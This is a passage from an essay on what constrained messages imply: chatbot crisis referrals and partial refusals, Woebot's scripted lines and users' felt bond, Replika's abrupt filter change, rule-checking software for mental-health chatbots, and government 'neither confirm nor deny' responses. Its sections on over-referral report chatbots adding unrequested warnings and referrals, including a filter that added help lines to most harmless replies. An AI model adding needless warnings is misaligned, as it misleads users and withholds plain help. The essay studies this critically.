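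Developers have good reason to make chatbots refer users too often, because a missing referral could contribute to a death, which is worse than offending someone with a needless one. In some places the law also requires referrals. Tang and colleagues note that California's SB 243 obliges chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. A user who knows about the law has less reason to think that the chatbot wants to be rid of her, because the law offers another explanation for the referral. A referral also leaves her to decide what to do, unlike an alert to a parent or friend.

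Still, if a chatbot recommends a doctor to everyone who mentions a glass of wine, people will learn to ignore its recommendations, even when they need a doctor. Users in Tang and colleagues' study suggested that the chatbot should first ask what they meant. A professional described how clinicians do this with suicidal thoughts. They ask whether the person has a plan, then whether the person has the means to carry it out, and become more concerned with each yes.

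Asking is also more open than referring. A chatbot that gives a crisis number without explanation implies that the user may be suicidal, and she can't easily correct this because it hasn't been stated. If the chatbot asks "Are you thinking about suicide?", she can answer yes or no. Some people in danger will say no, so the chatbot can't rely on the answer alone.

### Rules about outputs and rules about impressions

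Developers publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of principles, according to *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their makers' rules.

Such rules can restrict either what a model says or what it leads people to believe. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a rule that the model should provide information without giving regulated advice, such as medical or legal advice. A reviewer can check this output restriction by reading the reply. The same list includes a rule against lying, which depends on whether the reply is true. Even a strict ban on lies would permit a true sentence that misleads, so a rule against creating false impressions must also cover what the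 user is likely to conclude.

The reply to the man who remarked on alcohol and ageing shows how much the two kinds of rule can differ. It gave no medical advice and contained no lie, but it left him believing he was under suspicion. To satisfy a rule about impressions, the chatbot could have said that many people notice the same change as they get older, and that he might mention it to a doctor if it bothered him. If the referral had frightened him instead, he would have wanted to hear that his own tiredness was harmless, and the chatbot could not have told him that without breaking the rule on medical advice.

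A rule about impressions would also count against partial compliance, whose appeal depends on the user not noticing what is missing. Li and colleagues describe OpenAI's *safe completions* as replies that address the user's underlying need without the harmful details. These are similar to partial compliance but need not depend on the user missing the omission. A chatbot can explain how a poison affects the body and say that it is leaving out the doses, so the user knows what she hasn't been told. If it doesn't say so, she may think the explanation is complete.

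Politeness and honesty can conflict here, as they do between people. One user in Tang and colleagues' study liked the wording of the companion app Replika, which says that it is still learning how to talk about a topic. This lets her save face by putting the fault on the software. But if the company has banned the topic, the sentence is a white lie, and she may come back next month to see whether the chatbot has learned. Another user suggested that the chatbot could say it makes mistakes and doesn't want the user to be hurt by one, which is both kind and true.

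The main difficulty with a rule about impressions is that the same words leave different people with different impressions. A gentle refusal comforts a new user and irritates someone who has seen many. Chatbots have an advantage over the clinic's receptionist, who can say only two sentences and must repeat one of them if the patient asks what it means. A chatbot can explain why it is declining, ask what the user took it to mean and correct any misunderstanding.

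There is little evidence yet on whether such rules work, though developers do test for compliance. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that the company was releasing the prompts it uses to check how well its models follow each principle, and *SpecEval* uses other models as judges. Such a judge can spot a forbidden diagnosis, but when it assesses whether a reply is misleading, it is predicting what a person would conclude, and that prediction needs checking against real people. No published experiment appears to have compared the beliefs of users whose chatbot follows a rule about the impressions it gives with those of users whose chatbot doesn't. The Bangalore study comes closest, because the researchers wrote the extra sentences with the patient's likely conclusion in mind.

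Rein and colleagues' results suggest that writing a good rule may not be enough. They took criteria that models had failed to meet and showed each model its own reply beside one that met the criterion. When told the criterion, the model could usually pick out the reply that met it, but when asked instead which reply was better, it usually chose its own. Failures of this kind made up 85% of the total, weighted by how much the clinicians thought each criterion mattered. Nobody had trained the models on these criteria, however, so a developer might do better by training a model on the rule it wants followed.

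The rules also don't apply to every chatbot built on the same model. OpenAI (2025), for example, says that customising a chatbot should never override the more important principles in the Model Spec. It encourages other companies that use its models to follow this too, but doesn't require it as long as they keep to its usage policies. Two chatbots built on the same model can therefore refuse in quite different ways, and a user who has learned what one chatbot's refusals mean may misread the other's.

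## Companion and therapy chatbots with pre-written or filtered lines

Unlike ChatGPT and Claude, which compose each reply as they go, Woebot, a therapy chatbot launched in 2017, could send only lines that people had already written. Its maker, Woebot Health, says that its writers wrote every line and its clinicians reviewed them. Woebot could not send the sentence "I care about you" unless they had approved it, but many users still told the company that Woebot cared about them.

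### How Woebot chose its lines

Woebot taught *cognitive behavioural therapy* (CBT), in which people learn to notice and question unhelpful thoughts, through chats of up to ten minutes. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, describe how an early version picked its replies:

1. Woebot asked what was going on in the user's life and how she felt. She could choose a suggested answer or type her own.
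2. If she typed, software at certain points classified her words to decide which branch of a decision tree to follow.
3. Woebot sent the reply prepared for that branch, followed by a lesson or exercise.

This closed set was far larger than the clinic's two sentences, but Scientific American noted that the software still couldn't compose its own answers. Woebot Health saw this as a safety feature. Some chatbots that write their own replies had declared their love to users or called them bad people, and a scripted chatbot can't do either unless somebody writes the line.

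Reviewing lines in advance works less well against implied claims than against explicit ones. When a user said she was lonely, Woebot said it was sorry and added, "I guess we all feel a little lonely sometimes". "We all" implies that Woebot gets lonely too, though the writer presumably wanted to reassure users that loneliness is normal. Woebot had told her on the first day that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person.

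### Users who felt that Woebot cared

In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) measured users' relationship with Woebot using the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire about how well a patient and therapist work together. Four of its twelve items concern their emotional bond. The researchers replaced "therapist" with "Woebot", and 36,070 users rated each statement from 1 to 5 within five days of starting to use it.

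| Bond item (shortened) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Woebot and I respect each other | 4.20 |
| Woebot likes me | 3.89 |
| Woebot appreciates me | 3.73 |
| Woebot cares about me even when it disapproves of what I do | 3.54 |

Woebot users' average for the four items on bond was 3.84, compared with 4.0 for individual CBT and 3.8 for group CBT in published studies of human therapists. Users with the highest possible score on a short depression test still averaged 3.78, so the bond wasn't limited to people who were feeling well.

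The comparison with human therapists is rough. Darcy and colleagues did not test the differences statistically. The patients in the other studies had answered after two to eight weeks of therapy, and those in group CBT were being treated for chronic tinnitus. Only about a fifth of the 177,212 eligible Woebot users completed the questionnaires in time, and people who disliked the app had probably stopped opening it. Woebot also asked the questions itself, which may have made some users answer politely. All five researchers worked for Woebot Health, which they list as a limitation of the study.

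The scores also don't show what users meant by "cares". A user who agreed with the statement might have thought that the software had feelings, that it behaved attentively, or that its makers wanted to help her. One participant in the earlier trial said that Woebot "felt like a real person that showed concern", which describes an impression more than a belief. Darcy and colleagues suspect that Woebot's openness about being a robot strengthened the bond. They did not test this, but if they are right, a disclaimer can make an implied claim of care more persuasive.

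The company later compared scripted lines with generated ones by giving 160 adults one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*). The scripted version correctly described users' problems back to them 69% of the time, compared with 98% for the version that generated text. By the end, both groups rated their bond with the chatbot 3.9 on average. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference, but writing the lines in advance doesn't seem to have made users feel much less cared for.

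Only 34% of the people with the scripted version correctly identified which version they had. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot is choosing from a script can't take that into account when interpreting its replies.

The version that generated text followed rules against giving diagnoses, medical advice or offensive replies. Campellone and colleagues read all 2,207 generated replies and found no violations. When one user said only that they were hungover, the chatbot replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply passed every check, although it seems to approve of heavy drinking and they classed it as undesired behaviour.

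Woebot Health shut down its app on 30 June 2025. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* also links the closure to a wider move from scripted chatbots to generative ones.

### Concern that no line states

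Suppose a student tells Woebot on Monday that she wants to start running again. On Thursday, before she has opened the app, it messages her to ask how the running is going. A reviewer reading the question's template would find no emotional claim in it. But under Searle's rules, someone who asks a question wants to know the answer. The message also shows that the sender remembered what she said and contacted her first, which would be good evidence of concern from a friend.

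Fitzpatrick and colleagues designed Woebot to ask users for a personal goal, tell them to expect regular check-ins, follow up on the goal and send a personalised message every day or two. The writers controlled the words, but much of the implied concern for users came from the message schedule and the stored goal.

A follow-up question about the student's running is much weaker evidence of concern when it comes from software. Suppose a friend who cares about her has an 80% chance of remembering to ask, and an acquaintance who doesn't care has a 10% chance (these numbers are invented). If someone asks, the odds that he cares rise eightfold. Woebot would send the question to every user who had set a goal, whether or not anybody cared about that user, so its question shouldn't change the odds.

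This is almost the opposite of the clinic's phone call, which was evidence of a problem regardless of the disclaimer. The student has been truthfully told that Woebot is like a book, and its question gives her no reason to doubt that. If she still feels cared for, she is probably applying a habit that serves her well with people.

The user may also be right that somebody cared. Whoever wrote Woebot's reply to lonely users presumably wanted to comfort them, just as someone writing a leaflet for bereaved parents wants to comfort the parents. That concern is real even though the writer has never heard of her.

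Regular check-ins also make silence meaningful. If a fault stopped Woebot's messages for a week, a user who expected them might feel forgotten, even though Woebot had sent nothing a reviewer could object to.

A company could avoid most of these implications by sending every user the same messages on the same days, but it would lose the features meant to keep people using the app. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite a review of online therapy programmes that found that typically only 56% of users completed the minimum. In their own trial of 70 students, 9% of the Woebot group dropped out, compared with 31% of a group who received an e-book about depression. The students' comments suggested that they valued features like the check-ins more than the lessons.

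### When Replika changed the subject

Replika is a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or romance. It generates its replies instead of choosing them from a script, but its maker, Luka, can filter them. Luka advertised it as "The AI companion who cares", so users could infer that it cared from the advertising as well as from its timing and follow-up questions.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when Luka tightened Replika's filter. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere without warning. When users tried to start it, companions that had always joined in now replied "let's change the subject".

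That line is a polite way to avoid a topic, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject it. But users compared it with what their companions had said the week before. If a human partner suddenly responded like this after months of affection, the most likely explanation would be that they had lost interest. Many users described the change as sexual rejection and heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide helplines.

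The change came from a rule that applied to everyone, so it was not evidence of how any companion "felt" about its user. But a uniform policy can keep users from inferring such feelings only if they know about the policy, and users were reportedly unsure why the change had happened or how long it would last.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

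| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with terms suggesting poor mental health | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The proportion of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by about one point over the same weeks of 2022. But distressed users may have been more likely to post, so we can't infer from these figures what share of all users were upset.

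The researchers also read 100 posts that software had classified as sad. In 60, the writers linked their sadness to changes in the companion, and in 40 to losing it altogether. An explanation from Luka could have corrected users' belief that their companion was rejecting them. It would have helped less with the belief that the companion they knew was gone, because the companion's behaviour really had changed.

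To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that their app had been updated. Some read that their companion had become cold and now rejected their attempts to spend time together, while others read that it hadn't changed. On a 100-point scale of mourning, the first group averaged 51 and the second 8. This shows that people expect to grieve if a companion rejects them, but not that they would infer rejection from a neutral line, because the scenario stated the rejection explicitly.

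Half of each group also read that the company would let users return to the original companion. This offer lowered mourning for the cold companion from 51 to 39. But among people whose companion hadn't changed, it raised mourning from 8 to 16. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made them suspect a hidden difference. The company didn't say in the offer that anything had changed, but companies don't usually offer to restore something that is still there.

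In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues divided 302 users into three groups. One group imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands more people and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them. Their mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 in the group whose companion hadn't changed. A companion that says "I love you" to every user conveys nothing about any one of them. Making this obvious should stop a user from thinking that the companion has singled her out, but the experiment suggests that she might grieve over losing that belief.

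Luka reversed the change on 24 March, but only for people who had joined before February. Its chief executive said the company had to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". By calling the companions partners, the company accepted its users' description of what they had lost.

Similar reactions have followed other updates. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) discusses Replika, the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, and a study of 30 disruptions to companion apps. Reddit posts expressing anxiety, stress, grief or suicidal thoughts increased immediately after those disruptions. Some of these reactions were stronger when users had little support through the change.

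### Rules for mental health chatbots

In October 2026 Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, described four checks that software can apply to a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled what the checks should require:

- If the user may be in crisis or is harming herself, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers.
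- If her problems seem moderate or worse, it must suggest a licensed professional.
- It must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
- If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, it must not affirm the behaviour or give a numerical target.

The last check partly covers implication. It blocks a reply such as "1,200 calories is too low", which argues against a target but still gives the reader a number to aim at. None of the checks covers implied care or rejection. Under the rules, "validating the emotion is always acceptable", and the software records whether a reply does this but doesn't act on the result. A cold reply can therefore pass, and so can one that implies a devotion no software has. The checks also look at only one message and one reply at a time, so they can't detect that a companion has become colder since yesterday.

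Lyu and colleagues tested the checks on replies to 500 borderline health prompts that most of a set of safety models had judged harmless. The software left 56 replies alone, replaced 80 and added a line recommending professional help to 364. In 359 of those 364, it added the line because it couldn't tell how distressed or impaired the user was and assumed the worst. A user who saw the line would probably infer that something she wrote had sounded worrying. The clinicians had not yet approved the wording of the added line or the replacement messages, and nobody had evaluated either. Lyu and colleagues say the system isn't ready for real users.

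Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, defines *therapeutic communication* broadly, as "any verbal, non-verbal, or written interaction" in a clinical or professional setting that is intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental health concerns. Its examples include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. Licensed therapists may not let AI interact with clients in this way.

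The definition therefore covers non-verbal conduct. If a therapist's software checked on a client the morning after a difficult session, the Act could arguably cover the timing as well as the words. But the Act allows AI to send appointment reminders, and a client might take a well-timed reminder as a sign of concern. The definition depends on what the communication is intended to do, so it doesn't cover care that a client infers from a message with no therapeutic purpose.

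A separate clause, which doesn't use this definition, covers companies that offer chatbots directly to the public. It bans them from providing or advertising therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Replika's maker could argue that it sells companionship, although the Act's definition of therapy includes services provided to "improve" a person's mental health. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Woebot's maker might have tried to use that exemption, since the chatbot compared itself to a self-help book, but Woebot had closed a month earlier.

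The Act also limits what software may learn about clients by barring therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Software that can't detect loneliness can't choose a comforting line because of it, so its messages are less likely to imply that it has noticed how the client feels. It's less clear whether the rule would stop a client from picking "lonely" from a menu, as Woebot's users could.

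### Whether felt care can help anyway

Some people who feel cared for by a chatbot may benefit even though nobody meant to convey care to them. In human therapy, a stronger working relationship predicts better results. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, 18 of 26 participants reported a bond with at least one chatbot, including 7 of the 12 with low wellbeing scores. *It happened to be the perfect thing* reports interviews with 19 people who used generative chatbots for their mental health. Many felt deeply understood, and some called the effects life-changing. Users don't have to believe anything false to benefit, since people can take comfort from a novel without thinking that its characters know them.

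Fitzpatrick and colleagues' trial offers some support. After about two weeks, students who had used Woebot averaged 11.1 on a 27-point depression scale, compared with 13.7 for those who had received the e-book. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. But Woebot also gave its users exercises, so the trial can't show that feeling cared for caused the lower depression scores. To test that, researchers would need to compare two versions of Woebot with the same exercises, only one of which remembered users' goals and asked about them.

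People who feel cared for by a chatbot are also vulnerable to the company's later decisions. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Replika forums, who on average felt closer to their companions than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. When Woebot closed, its users could at least keep the skills they had learned, but someone who used Replika for company had little left if the companion changed.

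A company can reduce this harm by warning users before a change and explaining that it applies to everyone. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), users learned of the closure by email about two months beforehand and could download their conversations. No published study appears to have measured whether the warning made them feel less abandoned.

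## Officials who neither confirm nor deny

Governments have tried harder than any chatbot company to stop people from drawing conclusions from approved statements. When asked about a secret, officials reply that they can neither confirm nor deny it. Fifty years of lawsuits give a good idea of when this reply works.

### The ship behind the "Glomar response"

In the early 1970s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor with a commercial ship, the Glomar Explorer. The ship made the phrase "neither confirm nor deny" famous, though the phrase is older, as the title of the National Archives' *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer* indicates. In 1975 news organisations revealed the operation, then reported that the CIA had tried to talk the media out of covering it. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, asked for the CIA's records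 of those conversations under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public see government documents unless an exemption applies.

The CIA answered that the government's involvement "can neither be confirmed nor denied", and that even the existence of such records was secret. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), Judge Wright compared this answer to refusing to hand over a document that reads either "yes, we have records" or "no, we don't". If the CIA had merely refused to release its records, Phillippi would have learned that it had some.

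Lawyers now call this reply a *Glomar response*. The court did not decide whether the CIA's refusal was justified. It sent the case back because the CIA should first have explained its position in public, in as much detail as possible. By then the government had retreated from its original refusal, because documents it disclosed in a Los Angeles tax case showed a connection with the ship. According to a later opinion in the same litigation, *Phillippi v. CIA*, the new Carter administration gave up the refusal and acknowledged the CIA's responsibility in May 1977.

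### When an answer reveals nothing

An output reveals nothing about a fact when its probability is the same whether or not the fact holds:

P(output | fact) = P(output | no fact)

If this is true of every output in the closed set, the *mutual information* between the fact and the output is zero. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

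Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 10% chance that an agency runs a certain secret programme, and asks its officials whether it does. If the programme exists, they always decline to answer. If it doesn't, they either decline or truthfully deny it. The journalist's conclusion from "we can neither confirm nor deny that" should depend on how often officials decline when the programme doesn't exist.

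| Officials decline when there is no programme | Probability of a programme after they decline | Average information in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| Half the time | 18% | 0.09 bits |
| Always | 10% | 0 bits |

The middle figure can be worked out by counting refusals across 1,000 hypothetical questions of this kind. In 100 cases there is a programme and officials decline to answer. They also decline in 450 of the 900 cases where there is no programme, so 100 of the 550 refusals conceal one. The officials use the same words in every row, so a reviewer who read only those words couldn't tell whether a refusal showed for certain that a programme existed or revealed nothing about it.

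Shortening the list of outputs doesn't guarantee secrecy either. A choice among *n* outputs conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, which limits how many possibilities a listener can tell apart but not how serious they are. A terrorist group needs only one bit to learn whether a particular member is an informer. Bits also add up over several questions, so three truthful yes-or-no answers can identify one informer among eight people.

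Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) defines a related condition for computer systems, called *non-interference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first does with a given set of commands changes what the second can see. A programmer who wants to protect a secret file must therefore consider everything an outsider can observe, which may include how long the computer takes to reply.

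Officials have the same problem with delays. If they reply at once when they have no file but take three weeks when they find one, the delay reveals that the file exists, even if the wording is identical. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, lets public bodies decline to answer without first checking whether they hold anything. The guidance doesn't mention timing, but an official who hasn't looked for a file can't reveal that it exists by how long she takes to reply.

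### Why the British answer must not vary

The ICO says the reply is meant to leave entirely open whether a public body holds the information, so that "no inferences can be drawn". Public bodies may therefore use it even when they hold nothing. The Greater London Authority, for example, refused to confirm or deny holding information about whether the mayor, Sadiq Khan, had an official car. Either answer could have helped somebody planning to attack him.

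The fullest explanation of the rule comes from a 2003 case in Northern Ireland about a man named as an agent inside a terrorist organisation. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025), in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, quote the judge's reasoning, which considers each answer the government might give:

1. If it confirms that someone is an agent, terrorists may kill him.
2. If it denies that he is one, they may turn their suspicion on somebody else.
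3. Once it has denied it for one person, people will take a refusal to comment about the next as a sign that he is an agent.
4. If it denies it for everyone, the denials become meaningless.

Like a uniform refusal, the fourth policy meets the mathematical condition because the answer never varies. But officials would have to lie whenever the person was an agent, while "neither confirm nor deny" gives the same protection without a lie.

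Grice's account of conversation also allows for this reply, since a speaker can opt out of cooperating by saying that his lips are sealed. The listener then has no implicature to work out, because the speaker has openly stopped trying to be informative. She can still treat his refusal as evidence if he refuses only on certain subjects, so consistency matters more than wording. A British tribunal held in 2008 that officials must give the response "invariably", and the ICO quotes a ruling that otherwise "an inference will inevitably be drawn".

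In practice no government declines to answer everything. The ICO tells public bodies to identify the types of information that call for the reply and treat each type consistently, rather than use it as a blanket response. Someone then has to decide which type a question belongs to, and people can learn from that decision. In October 2026 an MP asked whether Foreign Office officials had met August Hanning between 1998 and 2005, and the minister replied that the government does not comment on intelligence matters (UK Parliament, *August Hanning*, 2026). This revealed little, since Hanning was head of Germany's foreign intelligence service during those years. If the minister had given the same reply about someone with no known link to intelligence, people would have wondered whether there was one.

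Officials can therefore protect a secret by declining every question on its topic, such as meetings with foreign spies, whatever the answers are. If they declined only the questions with awkward answers, each refusal would imply that the answer was awkward.

### An agent whom MI5 confirmed

MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, broke the rule in the case of an agent known as X. The BBC was investigating claims that X was a dangerous extremist who had abused two women. In June 2020 MI5's head of communications told the BBC reporter Daniel De Simone that X was an agent. When the government went to court in 2022 to stop the BBC naming X, a senior MI5 officer testified that the agency had neither confirmed nor denied that X was an agent.

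One of the women, known as Beth, was suing MI5 for failing to protect her. She asked to be told, if only in private, whether X had worked for MI5. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, refused in 2024. It reasoned that the policy relies on "absolute consistency" and that agents would lose their guarantee if MI5 weighed each case separately. Lord Justice Singh recorded in *BETH v Security Service* (2025) that MI5 had at least two written policies on when it could depart from the rule, which it had not mentioned in its evidence.

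De Simone had kept notes and recordings, and MI5 admitted in January 2025 that the evidence was false. But it would neither confirm nor deny X's status until just before a hearing that June. Carr and colleagues objected that this cast formal doubt on De Simone's truthfulness. He had sworn that MI5's account of their conversations did not match his memory, so the government's refusal to confirm X's status, though designed to imply nothing about X, implied that De Simone might be wrong.

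MI5 apologised and paid Beth compensation in 2026. That July, Lawless (2026) reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that a tribunal had found that MI5 repeatedly gave "a false account". On 3 November the High Court ruled that neither MI5 nor its staff would face contempt proceedings (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026).

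### When people already know

A uniform answer leaves listeners believing what they believed before. If they were already almost certain, they stay almost certain.

In 2010, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about killing people with drones. The CIA gave a Glomar response, arguing that admitting it had any records would show that it was at least interested in drone strikes. While the case was in court, President Obama discussed the strikes in an online video forum, and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, gave a speech confirming that the United States carried them out. CIA director Leon Panetta had said in 2009 that he couldn't go into particulars, but that the strikes were very precise and "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leaders.

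None of the officials had said that the CIA held documents about drones, and Panetta had openly declined to give details. But in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), Chief Judge Garland reasoned that Panetta could hardly have assured an audience of the strikes' precision without having looked at a single document. Garland therefore considered his remarks "tantamount to an acknowledgment" that the CIA had such documents, and refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". The court held the CIA to what Panetta had implied and overturned an earlier ruling that had favoured the agency.

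The ACLU did not automatically get the documents. Garland left open whether the CIA could give what it called a "no number, no list" response, admitting that it had records but refusing to count or describe them. Such a response reveals that the number of records isn't zero and is meant to reveal nothing else.

Something similar happened in London in November 2026. Newspapers had reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a *technical capability notice*, an order that apparently required it to keep its users' data available to the intelligence agencies in readable form. The Home Secretary argued that even confirming that the notice existed would damage national security. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the government's evidence was that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" it.

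Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), who heard the case at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, list a *Times* report that "Home Office sources" had confirmed the order. A *Financial Times* article included both the Home Office's refusal to comment and remarks about the order from two senior government figures. The government said it had investigated the reports and identified no source. The tribunal confirmed that the order existed anyway, without yet deciding whether it was lawful. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, call this the first time a court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

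The press office may have used the formula perfectly, but readers could also see what the unnamed sources said, and the mathematical condition applies to everything people can observe. A deployer that controls every word its chatbot says has the same problem if an employee explains the rules to a reporter.

Courts sometimes let officials refuse to confirm or deny something that is already public. In one case, former police officers had talked in a BBC documentary about using agents inside a far-right party. A tribunal still let the police refuse to confirm or deny, because official confirmation is a firmer basis for inferences than a television programme. FOIA Wiki describes a similar American ruling, which found that President Trump's tweets about an investigation into him did not officially acknowledge it, since press reports had prompted them.

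A restriction on what officials say may be worth keeping even after it has stopped preventing people from inferring the answer. In the Glomar litigation, the president's national security adviser warned that official acknowledgment could severely damage foreign relations. A government that has lost a submarine can presumably overlook a newspaper story more easily than an official admission.

### Do people read silence correctly?

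The journalist in the worked example reasoned perfectly, but real people may not. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a well-known economic argument about how people ought to interpret silence. It concerns sellers who can prove how good their products are but don't have to.

Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. If all sellers stay silent, buyers will assume the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 can do better by showing it. Buyers will then expect a silent seller to have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so sellers with a 3 speak up too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also speak up. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by speaking, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this *unravelling*.

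Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people treat silence as bad news in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or say nothing, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more the closer the guess was to the number, and the first earned more the higher the guess.

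According to the theory, a guesser who gets no report should assume the number is close to 1. Senders did mostly show favourable numbers and withhold bad ones, but when they stayed silent, guessers guessed too high on average. Senders expected this, so it made sense for them to hide more than the theory predicts. Guessers became more sceptical when they received feedback round after round.

Officials without a secret are like a seller with a 5, because they could reassure everyone with a truthful denial. If they do, refusing to comment implies that there is a secret. The uniform policy works only if officials with nothing to hide also refuse to comment, which may be hard for a minister accused of something the government hasn't done.

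The experiment suggests that many people would miss a selective refusal the first time. That does little to protect an informer, because the people hunting him may compare years of answers and have a strong reason to get it right. Outside the experiment, people may also infer too much. The players knew that the sender had a number and was free to show it, but somebody who has never heard of the official policy may take "we can neither confirm nor deny that" as a yes. The ICO recommends a policy that explains to the public when officials will use the reply, which should help prevent this mistake.

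### What a uniform answer costs

If an output doesn't depend on a fact, nobody can use it to respond to that fact. For an alert to reveal nothing about who is in danger, it must go to the same share of people who are safe as people who are in danger, such as 30% of each. A medical alert that every wearer of a device gets on the same day reveals nothing about anyone's health, so it can't warn any of them about a problem.

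Officials' refusal to confirm or deny harms particular people. X had reportedly told Beth himself that he worked for MI5, to frighten and control her. The tribunal's 2024 ruling meant she could not find out from MI5 whether this was true, although the question was central to her claim.

The refusal to confirm or deny also hurt a family in Belfast. In 1994, gunmen came through a hole in the fence between two neighbourhoods and killed Liam Paul Thompson. His family suspected that police had colluded with the killers or ignored warnings. The coroner wanted to publish a short summary of one secret police folder, and the Chief Constable eventually accepted a version of it. The Northern Ireland Secretary objected that any summary would confirm or deny that informers had been involved.

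Lords Sales and Stephens, in *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (2025), barred two versions of the summary, partly to protect secrecy and partly because a legal deadline had already made it impossible to finish the inquest. They also criticised an MI5 officer's affidavit for giving its reasons in theoretical and general terms. Reasons that general reveal nothing about the particular case, but they also leave a judge little to assess.

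Giving the same answer in every case can also hurt the innocent. If the police did nothing wrong in 1994, officials can't clear them by announcing that no informer was involved, because silence in the next case would then look like an admission.

### Random messages and universal ones

Officials could withhold less information by sometimes answering. In the middle row of the table, they toss a coin to decide whether to truthfully deny a programme that doesn't exist, and a refusal raises the journalist's estimate only from 10% to 18%. But if they toss again each time she asks, five refusals in a row raise her estimate to 78%, because officials would refuse all five times only once in 32 tries if the programme didn't exist. They can prevent this by tossing the coin once for each programme and keeping to the result.

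Random messages can also hide who needs help. Suppose 20 of a school's 1,000 pupils need to see a counsellor about something serious. If she calls only those 20 out of class, their classmates will know. If she also calls 80 others at random, a pupil who gets a call has a 20% chance of needing that help, but she has to hold 80 unnecessary meetings. She also couldn't call the same 20 back every week with a new random 80, because the repeated calls would reveal who they are.

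A universal message can work better when the truth must be kept from bystanders but not from the pupil herself. The counsellor could see all 1,000 pupils for ten minutes each. Classmates would learn nothing from the appointments, because the visible output would be the same for every pupil, and the 20 could still have a private conversation suited to their needs. The appointments would take about 167 hours, and each would have to last ten minutes, even if a pupil had just begun to talk.

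Courts attempt the same separation with secret evidence. The Apple case had a public hearing, a private one without the campaign groups that had also sued, and a closed one without Apple. A lawyer appointed to help the tribunal argued for whoever was excluded. The judges could consider the secret evidence without showing it to everyone, but the excluded parties could not answer what they had not heard.

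None of this helps if the recipient is the person who must not draw the conclusion. If the clinic calls a patient in because of her result, it can't keep her from suspecting why.
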